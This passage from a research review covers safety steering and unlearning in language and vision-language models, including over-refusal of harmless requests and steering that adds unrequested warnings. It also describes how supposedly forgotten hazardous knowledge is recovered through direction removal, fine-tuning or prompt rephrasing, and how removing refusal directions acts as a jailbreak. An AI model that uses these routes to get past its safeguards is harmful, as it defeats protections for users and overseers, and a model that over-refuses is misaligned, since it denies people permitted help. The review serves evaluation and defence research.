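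Two of the unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, shift the hidden states for cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When the researchers removed that direction, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Most of the knowledge was therefore still available, and a standard steering operation recovered it. The probability test can mislead, because models scoring 32–47% would seem to have lost most of what they knew.

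In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state returned some suppressed answers to first place. Removing a fact seems to require a wider change. In separate experiments, the researchers had to disable between 44 and 273 neurons to remove 15 of 18 facts. After they intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez, as one might expect if the fact is missing but related knowledge remains.

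Earlier work had found similar problems. The 2024 study *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* examined RMU, which trains a model to change its hidden states on hazardous text. It found that RMU mostly fills those states with "junk" that makes the model incoherent. Removing the junk restored most of the coherence and a significant part of the hazardous knowledge.

Deeb and Roger proposed a stricter test in October 2024. An attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, and the model is then tested on other forgotten facts that can't be inferred from those. 新智元 reports that accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning data didn't contain the tested facts, the model must have kept them in its weights. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that this is a stronger standard than resistance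 to known jailbreaks or a classifier's failure to find the information, because someone may later discover a new jailbreak.

However, an attacker may not need access to the weights. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which researchers from Microsoft and UMass changed the questions and used strategic prompts on models that had seemed to forget certain facts. They recovered the facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

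Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only hide knowledge, not erase it. It can still be worthwhile when users reach the model through a company's service and can't switch the steering off, as long as it withstands unfamiliar jailbreaks. It offers little protection when the weights are downloadable, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without steering.

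## What else changes when a safety direction is steered

Steering can change more than developers intended, even when users can't switch it off. A company that makes its chatbot refuse more harmful requests still wants it to answer harmless questions, write coherently and otherwise behave as before. Researchers have mostly checked for side effects by testing the model's general ability and counting how many harmless requests it refuses. These checks miss some large changes.

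### Refusing without judging a request harmful

A model might wrongly refuse a safe request that resembles an unsafe one. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program. In a successful jailbreak, the reverse happens and the model answers a harmful request. Both kinds of input can be used to test whether a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal.

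Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, ran this test on text-only chat models. They recorded hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting tokens later. At the end of the instruction, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it, but at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model refused. Removing the formatting tokens made the models refuse harmful requests much less often, which also suggests that refusal forms at those tokens.

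The difference between the harmful and harmless groups at the end of the instruction gives a *harmfulness direction*. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, as adding a refusal direction does, so the two can't be distinguished by counting refusals. But the directions are quite different. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between them, so moving a state 10 units along one changes its component along the other by only about 1.

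To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. The model answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusals, because a push towards refusing would have favoured "No". The unchanged answer is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is itself a word of refusal and the direction could have produced it even while raising the model's estimate of harm. When the request was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. The direction probably promotes words of refusal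 whatever they mean in context. Zhao and colleagues accepted that it may work in this shallow way after a reader of their online post objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Swapping the answer words, as Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did for their verdict direction, would make the test clearer.

Many refusal directions for VLMs, including the one in MARS, are taken from the last input token, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal in text-only models. Steering along such a direction could raise the refusal rate without changing how harmful the model considers a request. This may be enough to counter some jailbreaks, because Zhao and colleagues found that some weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. Wei and colleagues argue much the same for VLMs. This kind of steering would be less useful when a model has overlooked a hazard in a picture,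 because making it more likely to refuse doesn't help it notice the hazard.

The harmfulness signal can also help detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues classified requests by whether their hidden states were closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, this method was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. It also helped identify harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

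*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which also studied text, found that wrongly refused harmless prompts overlapped with answered ones in a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states. Removing a general refusal direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The rate on the harmless comparison requests was 0% both before and after, so this comparison can't show whether the edit reduces over-refusal. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions.

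### Measuring side effects across many behaviours

A refusal direction might also affect behaviour that has little to do with harmful requests. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured this in text-only models with 18 datasets, first released as a benchmark in September 2025. The datasets cover nine areas:

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with toxic statements about a group
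- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes
- answers that contradict the text the model was given
- factual claims with no support
- social behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing uncritically with the user), favouring certain brands, posing as a human and prolonging conversations
- reasoning
- honesty, including whether the model changes a statement's meaning when asked to rephrase it
- moral and political judgement.

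Siu and colleagues steer one area at a time and measure the others. They call the unintended changes *entanglement* and compute it as

entanglement = √((1/n) Σ (steered score − original score)²)

where the sum covers the n datasets outside the target area. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling. Suppose there are four other datasets. An intervention that lowers one score by 0.20 and leaves the rest alone has an entanglement of √(0.04/4) = 0.10. So does one that raises two scores by 0.10 and lowers the other two by 0.10. The measure therefore counts improvements as side effects, and it can't distinguish one serious failure from many small changes. The separate scores are needed for that.

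A separate measure, *effectiveness*, captures success on the target behaviour. It is the share of the gap between the unsteered score and a perfect score of 1 that steering closes. Raising the score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap, so effectiveness is 0.5.

In their main experiments, Siu and colleagues compared five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two find a direction by taking a difference of means, then either remove the component along it or reset that component to a reference level (affine editing). A third adds a difference of means computed from multiple-choice prompts. The other two add directions found with principal component analysis. In the standard setting, they rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount.

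In this benchmark, "refusal steering" means *removing* refusal, as an attacker would. Ordinary removal and affine editing were the most effective methods, with an effectiveness above 50% on Llama and Qwen, but they changed scores in nearly every other area. The models became more sycophantic and did more to prolong conversations. Accuracy on everyday moral questions fell by up to 26%. Llama's moral judgement and explicit bias became much worse, while Qwen's hardly changed.

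Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most across all the kinds of steering. The worst drop on a social behaviour was 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. Reasoning changed least, with an average entanglement below 2%.

The reasoning result matters because VLM researchers usually check for side effects with a test such as MMMU or ScienceQA, and a method could pass that test while still making a model more sycophantic. But steering can damage reasoning too. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, affine editing left LLaMA-3.1-8B hardly able to solve school mathematics problems. The two studies used different edits and tests. Siu and colleagues filtered out disruptive settings, and most of their reasoning questions needed only a short multiple-choice answer, while a mathematics problem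 usually takes several written steps.

Siu and colleagues didn't test adding refusal directions because, they say, it makes models refuse everything, and their models already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, which leaves little to improve. The first reason is too broad, because weaker or conditional steering can avoid blanket refusal. The second is a good reason for these plain requests, though jailbreaks would have left more room for improvement. The benchmark therefore shows that refusal directions are entangled with other behaviour, but it doesn't measure the side effects of safety methods that add them.

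A gate like the one in CAST, which applies steering only when a prompt resembles the target class, reduced the side effects of removing refusal without making the removal less effective. But when the researchers steered Llama to stop contradicting the text it was given, the model became partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral questions, even with the gate. For bias, the gate opened too often because the relevant prompts looked like ordinary instructions.

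One possible explanation, which Siu and colleagues present only as a hypothesis, is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and changing one also changes others. Another is that any sizeable edit disturbs the more fragile behaviours. Testing a random direction would help separate the two explanations, but none of the five methods uses one. The answers were also limited to 64 tokens, so the results may differ for longer answers.

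### Over-refusal in vision-language models

Over-refusal has the most direct evidence of any side effect of steering VLMs toward safety. Luo and colleagues tested DACO on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests paired with images that might trigger a refusal. The rates below are the shares of requests that the model refused. "Exaggerated risk" covers pictures with an alarming but irrelevant detail, "negated harm" covers requests that oppose a harm, and "counterintuitive interpretation" covers scenes that are easy to misread as harmful.

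| Method | Exaggerated risk | Negated harm | Counterintuitive interpretation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DACO | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Sparse coding without an SAE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Activation addition | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Safety prompt | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Simple addition doubled the refusal rate and a written safety prompt more than doubled it, while DACO added far fewer refusals. On 300 requests, DACO produced about six more refusals than no steering and differed from sparse coding by about three. The table is therefore better evidence that both dictionary methods avoid most over-refusal than that one outperforms the other.

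A faithful safety intervention must keep the refusal rate low on this test, because harmless requests don't contain the concept it is supposed to change. If the model refuses many of them, the intervention must be acting on something else, such as the mere presence of a cigarette or a knife.

A low rate is not enough, though, because a method that does nothing would score 0.09, the best result in the table. A method could also make the model more sycophantic or worse at reading charts without changing how often it refuses harmless requests.

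The count also misses changes in answers that still comply. In one example, a user wanted an advertisement for a family beach, and the picture included cigarettes. The unsteered model wrote the advertisement. With activation addition, the model lectured the user about smoking instead of writing it. With DACO, the model warned that smoking is harmful and then wrote the advertisement. Luo and colleagues call that answer moderate and balanced, and MOSSBench would count it as compliance. But the request was harmless, and steering added a warning the user hadn't asked for.

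### Safety that comes from broken answers

Steering can also make a model look safer by damaging its ability to write, since automatic judges may count broken text as safe. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *REINS* by sorting a text-only model's responses to harmful requests into four groups: harmful answers, clear refusals, other safe answers and collapsed text.

CorrSteer-A, one of the methods tested, steers with features that tend to be active when the model refuses. On AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, it lowered the harmful response rate from 49.1% to 0%, but the model had stopped working and every answer had collapsed. The attack success rate doesn't show this failure. It is 0% if the judge counts only harmful content, and 100% if the judge counts every answer without a refusal as a success for the attacker.

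Their main test used harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. In one, a user who claims to run a film's crowdfunding campaign asks how to make a large secret donation look like many small ones. The results for Qwen3.5-4B-Base were as follows, in percent:

| Method | Harmful | Refusal | Other safe answer | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 19.0 |
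| CorrSteer-A | 43.7 | 23.7 | 12.3 | 20.3 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| REINS with a gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 8.3 | 2.3 |

Refusal-SAE, an earlier method that Ding and colleagues adapted for the comparison, suppresses features that are more active for harmful prompts. It reduced harmful answers by 25.3 percentage points, but refusals also became slightly rarer and collapsed answers rose by 18.7 points, so most of the apparent safety gain came from broken text.

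REINS treats harmful and refusal features separately. It first has the model generate up to 32 tokens of its ordinary answer, without showing them to the user. It then finds the 12 SAE features that contributed most to those tokens and sets them to zero throughout the final answer. This weakens the harmful answer but doesn't give the model anything to say instead.

To supply a refusal, REINS boosts a fixed set of features for the first eight tokens. Ding and colleagues chose them by a score:

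score = mean activity in refusals − max(mean in neutral answers, mean in harmful answers)

Suppose a feature has a mean activation of 5 in refusals, 4 in neutral answers and 1 in harmful ones. It scores only 1, because it is nearly as active in neutral answers as in refusals. A feature with means of 3, 0.5 and 0 scores 2.5. The researchers also weighted the scores by layer and by the kinds of text that activate each feature. In this model, REINS boosts only two features.

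Suppressing harmful features or boosting refusal features alone worked less well than doing both. Suppression alone mostly led to safe answers without a clear refusal, while boosting alone left many harmful answers. Across three automatic judges, the full method's harmful rate ranged from 20.0% to 26.3% and its collapse rate from 2.7% to 3.5%, so the main result doesn't depend on one judge.

It is less certain that the features mean what their labels suggest. Of the 25 that REINS suppressed most often, 23 were active on harmful, manipulative or private text. But REINS's selection rule gives less weight to features associated with refusals or formatting, which makes this result more likely. For the crowdfunding request, the suppressed features were associated with buying drugs and looking up private addresses. Ding and colleagues interpret these as general support for harmful help, but the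 labels might not describe the features' effect in this context.

Without a gate, REINS had large side effects. On harmless versions of the same requests, the refusal rate rose from 3.67% to 22.33%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 7.25 to 3.15. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, fell only from 50.0% to 45.4%, so the side effects would seem much milder if judged by that test alone.

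Accuracy can stay the same when answers change, because an answer that becomes wrong may offset one that becomes right, and a switch between two wrong answers has no effect. Ding and colleagues therefore also compared individual multiple-choice answers, and found that 26.4% differed from the unsteered model's. When a gate limited steering to prompts resembling known harmful ones, this fell to 0.1%, refusals of the harmless versions fell to 4.67%, and the MT-Bench score recovered to 7.22. But the gate was calibrated on prompts from the same dataset as the test prompts, so it might miss harmful prompts disguised in unfamiliar ways.

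Similar problems could inflate safety scores for VLMs. When Luo and colleagues applied activation addition to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its safety scores rose while a measure of fluency fell from 0.917 to 0.691. DACO lowered fluency only to 0.905, so its gains are less likely to come from broken text. A few collapsed answers might still barely lower the average, but a separate count like the one in REINS would reveal them.

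### Declining questions that an image cannot answer

A model should also decline to answer a harmless question when the image doesn't contain the answer. If a user asks what colour a dog is and there is no dog, the model should say so. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) steers LLaVA-1.6 to do this more often. The paper distinguishes this *abstention*, which depends on the evidence, from safety refusal, which depends on harm.

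To find suitable SAE features, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions with "Unanswerable" as an option. They made some questions unanswerable by pairing them with the wrong image, asking about absent objects, adding false assumptions or removing the correct option. They kept only the examples the unsteered model handled correctly, then looked for features that were more active when it abstained and others that were more active when it answered.

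The method adds the abstention features' directions and subtracts the answering features' directions:

h′ = h + g · α · (Σ abstention directions − Σ answering directions)

In the main VLM experiments, each sum covers three features. The gate g, between 0 and 1, is larger when the abstention features are already active, which limits the effect on answerable questions. Steering applies only while the model processes the prompt.

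The results on UNK-VQA, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions about images, show the trade-off. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a correct abstention counting as correct for an unanswerable question:

| Method | Answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Prompt encouraging abstention | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 |
| Rejecting answers the model rates as doubtful | 30.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 |
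| Steering without an SAE | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 |

Steering raised accuracy on unanswerable questions by 17.1 points and lowered it on answerable ones by 6.0. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies, 2ab/(a + b), is low whenever either one is low. An ordinary average would rank the abstention prompt first, at almost 50%, even though the model answered hardly any answerable questions correctly with that prompt.

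The SAE itself may contribute little. Steering the hidden states directly, without a dictionary, came within half a point of Dr. No.

The benefit also depended on why a question was unanswerable. MM-UPD pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable version and counts a pair only if the model handles both correctly. Dr. No raised this score from 53.4% to 57.6% when the question didn't fit the image, from 37.2% to 45.5% when the options didn't fit the question, and from 24.6% to 30.2% when only the correct option was missing. By Hasanov and colleagues' figures, steering alone beat the abstention prompt only when the question didn't fit the image, though they write that it did so in all three cases. The prompt scored 50.5% when the options didn't fit the question and 37.7% when only the correct option was missing. Combining steering with the prompt beat the prompt alone in all three cases.

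The weak result for missing options is surprising, since the examples used to find the features included such questions. There may have been few of them, however, because only examples the model had already handled correctly were kept. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that abstention has no single universal direction.

A safety direction could still affect abstention, because a VLM can use similar words to refuse a harmful request and to decline an unanswerable question. To test this, researchers could steer the model towards refusing harmful requests and measure how often it declines answerable and unanswerable questions. They could then steer its abstention features and measure how often it refuses harmful requests.
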